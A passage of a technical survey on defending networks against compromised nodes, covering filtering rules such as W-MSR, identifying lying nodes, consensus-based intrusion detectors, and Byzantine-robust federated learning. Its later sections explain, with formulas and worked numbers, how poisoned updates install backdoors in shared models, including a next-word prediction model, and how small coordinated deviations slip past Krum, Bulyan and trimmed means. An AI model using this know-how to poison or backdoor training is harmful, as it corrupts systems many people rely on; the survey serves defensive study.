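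Gossiping nodes need new measurements to recover after the attacker leaves, while diffusion nodes are already taking them. With a step size of μ = 0.01, a captured diffusion node working alone would then halve its error about every 69 steps.

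## Filtering neighbours' values and removing suspect nodes, 2010 to 2026

An honest node in a network of peers can defend itself by ignoring extreme values, regardless of who sent them, or by identifying a compromised neighbour and cutting it off. Ignoring extreme values works from the first exchange but also discards honest readings. Removing a neighbour protects every later decision, but the evidence takes time to collect and sometimes points to an honest node.

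### Discarding the extremes

Local filtering is a rule by which each node discards its neighbours' most extreme values before averaging. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a version called W-MSR, short for "weighted mean-subsequence-reduced". The designer first chooses F, the number of compromised nodes that the network should withstand. At every step, each honest node then does the following:

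1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It looks at the values above its own and discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the ones that remain.

A false value can survive the filtering only if the node has discarded F others at least as extreme. At most F of these F + 1 values are false, so at least one is honest, and the survivor must lie within the range of the honest values. This holds however the nodes are linked.

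Dolev, Lynch and colleagues proposed a similar rule in 1986 for networks in which every node is linked to every other. Each node ignored the F highest and F lowest values it received and averaged a selection of the rest. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that later algorithms of this family can make an uncompromised node discard its own value when it is extreme, even though that is the only value certain not to come from a compromised node. W-MSR avoids this by always keeping the node's own value.

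In an example with four fully connected nodes, F = 1 and equal weights, the honest nodes start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the compromised node stays at 1. The table shows the first step.

| Honest node | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1 and 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 and 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.25 |

From then on, the two nodes at 0.25 discard both the compromised node's value and the third node's, so they stay at 0.25. The third node starts at 0.20 and covers two thirds of its remaining distance to 0.25 at each step.

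With plain averaging, the compromised node would have brought all three honest nodes to 1 by holding its own value there. The filter keeps them within the range of their own values, but they can still reach the wrong decision. They settle at 0.25, while their true mean is 0.2, so a network that raises the alarm above 0.22 would raise a false one. If the compromised node stayed at −1 instead, they would settle at 0.15, and the network would miss an intruder if the threshold were 0.18.

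The honest nodes always discard the liar's 1 as the highest value. This leaves the honest 0.3, which they would otherwise have discarded, in the average. They still discard the honest 0.1 as the lowest value, so the average rises. In a fully connected network, one liar above everyone else always has this effect, and the honest nodes settle at the mean of their readings without the lowest one. The error shrinks as the network grows. With 21 honest nodes whose lowest reading is 0.1 below their mean, it is only 0.005.

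A malicious node can shift the honest nodes slightly further by sending a less extreme value. If it copies the highest honest value at every step, the three honest nodes end up at 0.26. LeBlanc and colleagues remark of a 14-node network that a malicious node could steer the others to any value in their starting range by holding that value. That isn't true of every network. In the four-node example, a malicious node that holds 0.3 moves the others only to about 0.258.

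The choice of F matters more. The next table adds a fifth node, also fully connected, so that two nodes can be compromised. The honest nodes still start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Nodes | Liars | F | Honest nodes settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One at 1 | 0 (plain averaging) | 1 |
| 4 | One at 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Two at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Two at 1 | 2 | 0.3 |

If F is one too low, the protection disappears, because each honest node discards one of the false values and averages in the other. With F = 2 the nodes are safe again, but they all end up at the top of their range. The node at 0.3 discards both honest readings below it and never moves, while the other two gradually rise to 0.3.

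### Network robustness

The filter always keeps honest values in range, but it can also prevent them from ever converging. LeBlanc and colleagues illustrate this with eight nodes in two groups of four. Each node is linked to every other node in its group and to exactly two nodes in the other group.

Suppose the first group reads 1, the second reads 0 and F = 2. A node in the first group receives exactly two values below its own, both from the other group, and discards them. A node in the second group discards the two 1s in the same way. No value changes, so half the network reports an intruder and the other half doesn't, even though nobody has compromised a node.

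This network is well connected by the traditional measure, connectivity, which is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the network. Its connectivity is 5. If nodes know the layout and can compare values that arrive by different routes, a connectivity of 2F + 1 is enough to withstand F compromised nodes, so this network could withstand two. But a filtering node uses only its direct neighbours' values, so it needs enough links out of its own group for some outside values to survive the filter.

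Network robustness measures this. A network is (r, s)-robust if at least one of these statements is true for any two separate groups of nodes:

- Every node in the first group has at least r neighbours outside that group.
- Every node in the second group has at least r neighbours outside that group.
- The two groups together contain at least s nodes with at least r neighbours outside their own group.

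Theorem 1 of the paper concerns malicious nodes, which can send any value but must send the same one to all their neighbours, as in a radio broadcast. If there are at most F of them, W-MSR is guaranteed to bring the honest nodes to a common value within the range of their starting values if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.

The two groups of four fail this condition for F = 2 because no node has three neighbours in the other group. They meet it for F = 1, where each node discards one of its two outside values and uses the other. In the example above, the gap between the groups then shrinks by 40% at every step.

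The condition is necessary because an attacker can prevent agreement in any network that doesn't meet it. Such a network contains two groups that together have at most F nodes with F + 1 or more neighbours outside their own group, and each group has at least one node with fewer. The attacker compromises the well-connected nodes and freezes their values. The remaining honest nodes in each group have at most F outside neighbours. If the first group starts at 0, the second at 1 and all other nodes somewhere in between, honest nodes in the first group discard all their outside neighbours' values as too high, and those in the second discard theirs as too low. The two groups therefore never agree.

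The proof that the condition is sufficient works by contradiction. The highest honest value can never rise and the lowest can never fall, so each approaches a limit. Suppose the two limits differ. One group contains every node near or above the upper limit, and another contains every node near or below the lower limit. Because the network meets the robustness condition and at most F nodes are malicious, some honest node in these groups has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group. It can discard only F of their values, so it includes at least one in its average and moves away from its limit by a definite amount.

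The same argument applies at the next step, with slightly narrower groups. After at most as many steps as there are honest nodes, one group has no honest nodes left. Then either the highest honest value is below its limit or the lowest is above its limit. Neither is possible, so the two limits must be equal.

Byzantine nodes, which can send different values to different neighbours, require a stronger condition. In any two separate groups of honest nodes, at least one node must have F + 1 honest neighbours outside its own group. A fully connected network therefore needs at least 3F + 1 nodes, the same number that Lamport and colleagues found for the Byzantine generals problem. If every node must send the same value to all its neighbours, 2F + 1 nodes are enough.

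LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to check whether an arbitrary network is robust. The direct method tests every pair of separate groups of nodes, and there are 3,025 pairs for eight nodes, 2.4 million for 14 and about 100 trillion for 30. Building a robust network is much easier than checking one. To withstand F malicious nodes, the designer starts with 2F + 1 fully connected nodes and links each new node to at least 2F + 1 existing ones. For one malicious node, each new node needs at least three links.

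In a simulation with 14 nodes, the attacker controlled the node with the most links. Under plain averaging, the attacker pushed the honest nodes' values out of their starting range and kept them from agreeing. With W-MSR, the values stayed in range and agreed, though more slowly when about half the links failed at random in nine steps out of ten.

### Working out which node is lying

A network that only filters never finds the attacker. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, asked when an honest node can identify compromised ones from nothing but the values its neighbours send. They describe the averaging as

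x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t),

where x holds all the nodes' values, A holds the weights they give each other, and u is whatever a node adds to the result that the rule prescribes. An honest node always adds zero. To identify the attackers, the observing node has to work out which entries of u are not zero.

An honest node can identify up to k colluding attackers if the network's connectivity is at least 2k + 1. If the connectivity is only 2k, everything the node learns about some other part of the network may come through just 2k nodes. If k of those falsify what they pass on and the other k don't, the honest node receives two consistent accounts with equal support, and it needs one more independent route to tell which is true.

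For k nodes that fail independently, a connectivity of k + 1 is enough to identify them. Faulty nodes have no information about the state of the network or each other's behaviour, so they are extremely unlikely to produce false values that are consistent. Both results hold for almost every choice of weights. If an unlucky choice makes a node unidentifiable, a tiny random change to the weights almost certainly fixes the problem.

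This method requires far more knowledge than filtering. Suppose a neighbour's value jumps from 0.2 to 0.5. The jump is correct if the neighbour has just averaged in high values from nodes the observer can't see, and suspicious otherwise. The observer has to reconstruct those hidden values from their delayed effects on the values it does see. To do this, it needs A, which contains the layout and weights of the whole network.

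The exact method also takes a lot of computation. In a network of 100 nodes with three attackers, there are 161,700 possible trios to tell apart. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore offer a method that needs less computation, for networks of weakly linked parts. It works with limited knowledge of the layout, but it catches only nodes that deviate by more than a threshold that depends on how the parts are linked.

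In the eight-node network with a connectivity of 5, filtering with F = 2 gets stuck even without an attack, but a node that knows the network's layout can generally identify two colluding attackers.

Kailkhura and colleagues studied an attack in which a node falsifies its first reading and then follows the averaging rule. No test of the averaging can detect this, because the false reading could equally have come from an honest node. Filtering still offers some protection, because it keeps the result within the range of the honest readings.

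*Distributed Detection of Malicious Attacks on Consensus Algorithms* (Patel, Khatana and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs much less information. In an honest network, the highest value held by any node never rises and the lowest never falls. The nodes find both by passing on the largest and smallest values they have seen, which takes D rounds if no two nodes are more than D links apart. Each node then checks whether any value that a neighbour sent during those rounds lies outside these bounds. It has to store only D values per neighbour and know an upper limit for D, so small devices can run the check. However, an attacker that changes its values slowly and stays inside the bounds will pass.

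### A network of intrusion detectors

*Robust Consensus-Based Network Intrusion Detection in Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Toulouse, Le and colleagues, 2016) also tests identification, in a system that itself detects attacks. Its software modules watch the traffic in different parts of a computer network. Each module uses labelled past examples to compute two log-probabilities for its current traffic, one assuming an attack and one assuming normal operation. The modules average each number by consensus and raise the alarm if the ratio of the two averages passes a set value.

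The traffic came from NSL-KDD, a public collection of labelled network connections. The only attacks the researchers kept were denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a system unavailable to its users. They simulated 1,000 decisions for each of several layouts with 9 to 25 modules. In each attacked run, they picked one module at random and made it add 0.5 to its running value for "attack" at every step.

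That is small compared with the log-probabilities, which lie between −20 and −55, but it accumulates. In a network of nine nodes, each addition raises the average by 0.056, so 100 steps raise it by 5.6.

The modules used two methods to find the compromised module. In one, the outlier test, a module flags any neighbour whose value is too far from its own. The permitted distance shrinks as the module and its neighbours approach agreement, because a fixed limit would soon be too loose. The two modules' common neighbours then vote on whether the flag is justified. In a ring or in the Petersen graph (ten nodes with three links each), adjacent modules have no common neighbours, so no module can confirm or refute the flag.

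The prediction test adapts the approach of Pasqualetti and colleagues. Each module runs a model of the whole network alongside the real averaging and compares its neighbours' messages with the model's predictions. At first the model is wrong about modules whose values it doesn't receive. As this error fades, the remaining difference between the messages and the predictions is the number that the compromised module adds.

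Both tests found the compromised module every time, and the prediction test needed fewer steps. The table shows how often the system raised a false alarm over normal traffic. The last column gives the share of real attacks that it missed with the prediction test; it missed none in the other cases. (A torus is a grid whose edges wrap around. The table omits a ring of 25, where one row of the published counts adds up to 1,058 instead of 1,000.)

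| Layout | No compromised module | No protection | Outlier test | Prediction test | Missed with prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 9 modules | 2.6% | 100% | 15.5% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Torus, 9 modules | 3.2% | 100% | 13.3% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Torus, 25 modules | 0.2% | 100% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Petersen graph, 10 modules | 2.4% | 100% | 12.4% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Random, 10 modules | 2.9% | 100% | 13.1% | 0% | 1.9% |

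Without protection, one compromised module out of 25 made the system raise an alarm over all normal traffic. The outlier test always found the compromised module, but many false alarms remained because the false additions had time to spread first.

The outlier test multiplied the computing time by between 4.5 and 27, depending on the layout, and the prediction test by between 18 and 141. (The published times are at most about 6 milliseconds for 1,000 decisions, and the shortest are too short to be plausible, so only the ratios are informative.)

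A real defender would probably get worse results. After identifying the compromised module, the modules kept it in the network and subtracted 0.5 from its values, a correction that was available only because the researchers had chosen that number. The attack was also simple, since the compromised module added the same number at every step, whatever the others did, and so behaved much like a random fault. A ring has a connectivity of 2, which by the rule of Pasqualetti and colleagues is enough to identify one random fault but not one clever attacker.

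Toulouse, Le and colleagues then tested removing the compromised module in *Defense Strategies against Byzantine Attacks in a Consensus-Based Network Intrusion Detection System* (2017). Each neighbour sets the compromised module's weight to zero and adds that weight to the one it gives its own value, so its weights still add up to 1. It can do this without knowing the rest of the network if each weight depends only on how many links the two modules have. The remaining modules reached agreement about as quickly as before, and in some layouts faster.

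The researchers conclude that the system becomes fully functional again. That is fair for the next decision, which starts from new readings. In the current decision, whatever the compromised node added before its removal stays in the average. If nine modules need 20 steps to find it, their average has already risen by about 1.1.

All the work above assumes a single attacker. *Protecting Consensus Seeking NIDS Modules Against Multiple Attackers* extends it to several attackers, acting independently or together, and tests two methods based on outliers and one based on reputation.

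### Honest nodes that see something different

A node can also stand out because it has seen something the others haven't. In *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning*, Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed (2024) look for agents whose own observations point to a different conclusion. In social learning, each agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each hypothesis. At every step, the agent updates its belief with a new observation, shares the result with its neighbours and averages it with theirs. After many steps, it may be hard to tell from an agent's belief what that agent observed.

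A central observer who records the shared beliefs can work backwards. For the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, the process becomes

new log-ratio = (1 − δ) × weighted average of old log-ratios + δ × new evidence.

Here δ sets how much a new observation counts. The observer estimates the weights from the record and subtracts the part that came from other agents, which leaves each agent's own evidence. The observer doesn't need to know the layout in advance.

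The test used photographs of buses and cars. Each agent had a small neural network and saw only part of the image. The central agent saw a car while the others saw a bus. The agents' beliefs favoured "bus" with a mean accuracy of 0.8, and the observer identified the odd agent with a mean accuracy of 0.99. These figures exclude the 28 of 100 training runs in which at least one agent's classifier did worse than chance.

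The "malicious" agent in this test ran the normal program and reported its observations without falsifying them. An honest sensor that was the only one near an intruder would look the same, so an operator who removed every such agent would sometimes remove the one with the most important observation.

Filtering has the same weakness. Suppose the fourth node in the four-node example is honest, so its reading of 1 is a real measurement. The mean of all four readings is then 0.4, but the nodes still settle at 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, they would miss the intruder.

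Ghods and Doostmohammadian (2025), in *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks*, use a milder form of exclusion that applies to single measurements. Each agent tracking a moving target predicts its next measurement, assuming the target keeps a nearly constant velocity. If the actual measurement is too far from this prediction, the agent ignores it and continues with the prediction. An agent that wrongly ignores a measurement loses only that measurement and stays in the network.

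In a simulation, an attack fed false data of different strengths to half the agents. Adding the check to an algorithm that already limited the influence of surprising measurements reduced the mean squared error by about 65%. Some weak attacks close to the threshold got through.

The check protects an agent whose sensor receives false data. But because it runs on the attacked agent, an attacker who controls the agent's program can skip it. The threshold also depends on the largest disagreement between any two agents, which somebody has to collect from the whole network.

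The published formula also multiplies part of the threshold at every step by a number that is greater than 1 for this model of motion. With a time step of 0.1, that part grows about 150-fold in 100 steps. In a long run, the agents would eventually accept almost any measurement unless they reset that part.

### The cost of filtering and the cost of removal

Each node discards up to 2F values at every step, even when there is no attack, and needs at least 2F links. But filtering requires no model of the network and no decision about which nodes are compromised, and the computation is little more than sorting a short list. Similar filters combine model updates from nodes that train a detector together.

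Removing a compromised node has no continuing downside, but wrongful removals of honest nodes accumulate. Suppose a network of 100 nodes has one compromised node, and a daily test flags a compromised node 99% of the time and an honest one 1% of the time. On the first day, the nodes will on average remove one honest node along with the compromised one. If they repeat the test every day and never readmit anyone, half the honest nodes will be gone after 69 days. Toulouse and colleagues do not report how often their tests wrongly removed honest modules, so it is hard to judge how the system would perform over months of use.

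Removing honest sensors by mistake can cancel the benefit of removing a compromised one. In the 11-sensor majority vote, removing one sensor that always lies lowers the error from 3.3% to 2.0%, but if the centre also removes two honest sensors, the error returns to 3.3%.

Removing a node from a peer network also removes its links. A ring of nine nodes becomes a chain of eight, and removing any node except the two at the ends then splits the network in two. An attacker who can make honest nodes look guilty could use the defence to split the network.

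Nodes can reduce such mistakes by filtering neighbours' values while they collect more evidence. Suppose they remove a neighbour only after the daily test has flagged it three days in a row. If the test's errors are independent from day to day, this catches 97% of compromised nodes in the first three days and wrongly removes one honest node in a million. A miscalibrated but honest sensor would still fail all three tests, because it makes the same error every day.

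## Detectors trained together and the node that poisons the shared model, 2017 to 2026

Nodes that train a detector together exchange changes to a shared model, and each node then installs the result. A false change can affect every decision the detector makes afterwards, whereas a false sensor reading affects only one. If an attacker has altered the model, every node has the fault, even after the attacker has left and the operator has repaired the compromised node.

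Engineers call this poisoning: corrupting training data or model updates so that the trained model misbehaves.

### How nodes train one model

A neural network's output depends on its parameters, which often number in the millions. To train the network, a node measures the network's error on some examples and computes the gradient, a list of how quickly the error rises as each parameter increases. The node then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

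In federated learning, a server coordinates this work. Each round, it picks m of the n participants and sends them the joint model G. Participant i trains the model on its own examples, which gives a local model Lᵢ, and sends back the difference. The server then computes

new G = G + (η/n) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G),

where η sets how far the joint model moves. The examples never leave the participants' devices, so the method suits private data such as typed messages.

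In a data centre, the server usually holds the training examples and gives each machine a share of the work. Peers can also train a model without a server. Each peer improves its own copy, exchanges it with its neighbours and combines the copies, much as in consensus. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines several nodes' updates into one, usually by averaging them.

### One false update against nine honest ones

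Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one Byzantine node can defeat any aggregation rule of the form

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where the V's are the nodes' updates and the λ's are fixed weights other than zero. Suppose node n is compromised and wants the result to be U. It sends

Vₙ = (1/λₙ)(U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁).

When the server multiplies this by λₙ, the honest updates cancel and F equals U.

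With ten nodes and a plain average, each node's update has a weight of 1/10. If the nine honest nodes send 1 and the attacker wants an average of −1, it sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The ten updates then add up to −10, so the average is −1 and the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest updates.

The attacker can offset a smaller weight by sending a larger number. With 1,000 nodes, it would send −1,999. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server would have to know which node to exclude. The formula assumes that the attacker knows the honest updates, but a rough guess is enough. If the attacker in the ten-node example guesses that the others' updates add up to 8 instead of 9, it sends −18, and the average is −0.9.

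### Replacing the shared model

An operator would soon notice if poisoning kept the shared model from becoming accurate. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) designed an attack that leaves the model's normal accuracy intact. It adds a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input has a certain feature. In their image tests, the model classified cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall.

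Painting a car is enough to trigger the error, so nobody has to tamper with the image when the model is in use. In a jointly trained intrusion detector, the trigger could be a pattern in the attacker's own network traffic, which every copy of the detector would then treat as normal.

The attacker first trains a model X that contains the backdoor, starting from the current joint model G. It then sends the server

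(n/η)(X − G).

The server multiplies this by η/n and adds the result to G, which gives X plus the honest participants' contributions. Those contributions nearly cancel each other out once the joint model is close to its final form, so the attacker doesn't need to know them, unlike the attacker in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues.

In the image test, the server picked 10 of 100 participants per round, and the attacker multiplied its update by 100. One malicious participant in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on other images. But the test images for each backdoor were all variations on three photographs, so the success rate for other green cars may be lower.

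Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested a model that predicts the next word a user will type, with 83,293 participants. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of them, or about eight, achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. An attacker who only corrupted the training data and otherwise followed the program needed many more participants. (The paper puts the number at 400 in one place and at 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in another.)

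The backdoor fades as honest participants continue to train, but even a fairly weak one in the word model still worked more than 20 rounds later. Backdoors last longest when honest participants rarely change the same parameters. Word representations make up 94% of the word model, and each participant changes only those for words in its own texts, so a backdoor triggered by a rare sentence is likely to survive. If the nodes stop training after they install the model, the backdoor does not fade.

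A server that could inspect each update could reject one 100 times the normal size. But many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This protects the participants' privacy but also prevents the server from identifying who sent the false update.

### Corrupted data on one computer

Corrupting the data can do more damage when only a few computers share the training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Disttack* on graph neural networks, which classify an item from its own features and those of the items it links to. Each computer trains on its share of the data. The computers then add up their gradients and all apply the same total, so one abnormal gradient affects every copy of the model.

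In Disttack, the attacker changes only the data on one computer, which still runs the normal program. For each link in a sample of the data, the attack estimates how much removing it would increase the error, giving extra weight to links between items on different computers. It removes the links with the highest weighted estimates and reverses features in the direction that increases the error. It also keeps linked items about as similar as before, which makes the changes harder to spot.

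The table shows the accuracy of two types of graph network, GAT and GraphSAGE, on data from the discussion site Reddit. Metattack is an older method that wasn't designed for distributed training.

| Data and network | No attack | Random changes | Metattack | Disttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, GAT | 94.0% | 95.0% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Reddit, GraphSAGE | 92.8% | 91.2% | 87.5% | 78.3% |
| Reddit with fewer links, GraphSAGE | 64.1% | 62.4% | 47.3% | 46.3% |

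Random changes do little, so the damage depends on which links and features are changed. Zhang and colleagues report that Disttack reduced accuracy up to 2.75 times as much as an earlier attack, but in the last row of the table it beats Metattack by only one percentage point.

All the tests ran on one server with four graphics processors. If each processor counted as one computer, the attacker controlled a quarter of the training data, far more than one of 100 participants would.

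### Rules that limit one update

The average fails in the ten-node example because the attacker can send any number. A coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately, avoids this problem. In the example, the median of nine 1s and one −19 is 1. As long as fewer than half the nodes are compromised, each parameter's median stays within the range of the honest values.

A trimmed mean drops the β highest and β lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, much like local filtering between peers. With β = 1, it also gives 1 in the example. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) gives the condition c ≤ β < m/2, where c of the m nodes are compromised. The server must therefore know an upper limit on the number of compromised nodes, and *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) lists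 this as a requirement of the rule.

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit τ to length τ. With τ = 1, the attacker's −19 becomes −1, and the average of the ten updates is 0.8. The limit has to stay close to the length of honest updates, which shrink as the model improves. If the nine honest nodes each send 0.1 and τ is still 1, the attacker's −1 outweighs their combined 0.9. An attacker can also send an update of length τ in every round, so that small shifts add up.

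Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which compares complete updates and selects one. A simpler version would select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat it. Suppose eight of ten nodes send 1. One attacker sends −99 to drag the average down, and the other sends about −10.1, the average of all ten values. The server selects the second attacker's update because the average has the smallest total squared distance to the values.

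Krum ignores distant updates. If the designer expects up to f of the n nodes to be compromised, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server applies the update with the lowest score. With n = 10 and f = 2, each score uses six neighbours. The honest updates score zero because each has seven identical neighbours, while the update of −10.1 scores about 741.

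The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so ten nodes can withstand three attackers. It also requires honest updates to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. For ten nodes, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length with one attacker, and less than a ninth with three. Nodes can reduce the variation by using more examples per update. But the gradient gets shorter as the model approaches its best parameters, so the condition is hardest to meet near the end of training.

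Krum compares updates by their total distance, so in a model with many parameters it can miss a large change to one of them. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary by about one unit in each. Two honest updates are then about 1,414 units apart. If an attacker copies an honest update and changes one parameter by 100 units, the copy is still only about 1,418 units from the other honest updates. Krum can easily select it, and the one false parameter may ruin the model.

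*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that rules that select one complete update can fail when false values affect different parameters at different nodes. Every update may then contain a false value, so none is safe to select. Taking the median of each parameter separately can still work, because most of the values for each parameter are correct.

A later rule, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of plausible updates, then takes a trimmed mean of each parameter. This blocks attacks that rely on a single large change, but Bulyan tolerates at most (n − 3)/4 compromised nodes out of n. With 51 nodes, it tolerates 12, while Krum tolerates 24.

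Many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and so uses more of the honest nodes' work. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. Their bounds on its error are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions.

### Small deviations that pass the filters

These defences relied on the assumption that an attacker must make large changes to do much harm. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that small changes are enough if several nodes make them in the same direction in every round. Unlike honest nodes' random errors, which largely cancel over many rounds, these changes accumulate.

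The attackers estimate the average μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from their own nodes' data. They then all send μ + zσ, with z small enough that some honest values are further from μ.

In the paper's example, 24 of 50 nodes are compromised. The attackers need two honest nodes with higher values to make their own value the median, and the paper calculates that z = 1.75 achieves this. That is slightly optimistic, because on average only one of the 26 honest nodes would be that far out. With z = 1.43, the expected number is two.

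Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. About a fifth of the 51 nodes shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without the attack, the model was 59.6% accurate, so the reported losses must be relative. The last column converts them to accuracy.

| Aggregation rule | Relative loss | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
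| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Every defence did worse than no defence. The trimmed mean in this test kept the values closest to the median, which would be 31 of the 51 if ten nodes were compromised. If the honest values were normally distributed, the ten false ones would raise the median by about 0.3σ, and all ten would then be close enough to it to be kept. They would make up almost a third of the remaining values instead of a fifth, and the result would shift by about 0.5σ, compared with 0.2σ for the plain average.

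Krum does worst because it applies a single update in full. If the parameters vary independently, two honest updates differ by an average squared distance of 2σ² per parameter, since both contain random errors. A false update at μ + zσ has no random error, so its average squared distance to an honest one is (1 + z²)σ² per parameter, or 1.81σ² when z = 0.9. A single compromised node can therefore send an update that is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, and Krum will tend to select it. The node needs good estimates of μ and σ, but Baruch and colleagues consider data from a few compromised nodes enough to obtain them.

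The same method can install a backdoor. With 12 of 51 nodes compromised, the attackers trained the model to give one chosen answer whenever an image had a bright square in the corner. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% of such images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under the plain average. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56% under the three defences. An operator training a model for a new task might not find the lower accuracy suspicious, because they would have no earlier result to compare it with.

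A plain average still doesn't solve the problem, because a single node can shift it to any value. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could prepare for both cases, whether or not the system uses a plain average, by having one node send a huge update and the rest send small ones.

### Honest nodes with unusual data

The proof for Krum assumes that all honest nodes draw their examples from the same source, but nodes in a detection network often don't. If nine cameras see mostly cars and a tenth, near a depot, sees mostly buses, the tenth camera's honest updates will differ from the rest. Krum would rarely select them and a trimmed mean would discard many of their values, so the joint model would learn little about buses.

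Researchers now measure robustness relative to how much honest nodes disagree. In the definition that several recent papers use, a rule's output F must satisfy

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest nodes),

where the xᵢ are the honest updates and x̄ is their average. A smaller κ means a better rule. But even a good rule permits a large error if the honest updates differ widely, because a false update can then be far from x̄ without standing out.

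Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this variety. The attacker trains the backdoored model with a penalty for anything the server's detector would flag as abnormal. They also found that Krum made their attack more effective, probably because Krum applies the selected update in full, so the attacker no longer has to scale it up to survive the averaging.

One remedy is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the median or Krum. This reduces the differences between honest updates that the rule has to tolerate. It still conflicts with secure aggregation, because the server needs access to the individual updates to compare them.

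### Giving several nodes the same work

Two honest computers that process the same examples with the same model should get the same gradient. A server can therefore give each piece of work to several computers and compare the answers, instead of trying to work out whether an unusual update is honest.

Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, describe an earlier method called DRACO that recovers exactly the result a network with no attackers would produce. To withstand q compromised computers, it needs at least 2q + 1 copies of every piece of work. With one attacker, three copies are enough because the two correct answers outvote the false one, but this triples the computation. Ten attackers would require 21 copies.

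Konstantinidis and colleagues' own method, Aspis, uses fewer copies at the risk of letting some false results through. In one example with seven computers, it splits the work into 35 pieces and gives each piece to a different group of three. Every computer processes 15 pieces and shares five of them with each of the others. The server flags as suspect any computer that disagrees with more than q others.

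A single attacker loses every vote in this arrangement. If it falsifies all its answers, it disagrees with all six other computers, and the server identifies it immediately. Two colluding attackers have a majority in the five groups that contain both of them. If they falsified their answers in all five, each would disagree with five honest computers, more than the limit of two. They can falsify only two of the 35 pieces without being identified.

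Konstantinidis and colleagues report that their methods were on average 25% more accurate than the best existing ones in image tests with the most sophisticated attacks. A variant meant to catch weaker attackers, who are chosen at random and rarely change, found all of them within about five rounds.

Repeating calculations on other computers would also expose an attack like Disttack if those computers had clean copies of the same data. But this requires a reliable server that holds all the data and distributes it. In federated learning, each participant keeps its own examples, so nobody else can repeat its calculation. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore exclude federated learning from the scope of their method.

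### Robust training without a server

Each peer must defend itself, and a compromised node can send each one a different false model. Earlier methods for sparse networks clipped neighbours' updates to a limit, but the limit was hard to choose. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) note in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* that one proposed limit could be calculated only by someone who already knew which nodes were compromised. They also note that these methods need well-connected networks, because the honest nodes must stay connected to one another even if the compromised ones are removed.

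In their alternative, nodes have no fixed neighbours. Every round, each honest node trains its model, requests the models of s randomly chosen peers and combines them with its own by a robust rule. A compromised node can answer requests but can't send its model to a node that hasn't requested it. If one node in a network of 100 is compromised and s is 10, about ten honest nodes receive its false model each round, and each of them has ten honest models, including its own, to compare it with.

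With more attackers, an honest node may by chance request models from too many of them. Suppose 20 of 100 nodes are compromised and each honest node requests 15 models. The chance that at least half of a node's 16 models, counting its own, are false is 0.19% per round. With 80 honest nodes, this would happen to one of them about every six or seven rounds. If each requests 30 models instead, the chance that it happens to any of them in 1,000 rounds is only about 2.5%.

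El Mrini and colleagues prove that the required number of requests grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. This reduces requests modestly with 100 nodes and greatly with a million. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of nodes compromised, the method was about as accurate as one in which every node contacts every other.

Their proof also shows the effect of differing data. Part of the remaining error shrinks with more rounds of training. Another part is proportional to

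G²(b̂ + 1)/(s + 1),

where G² measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ and b̂ is the highest number of compromised nodes that any honest node picks in one round. Further training doesn't reduce this part.

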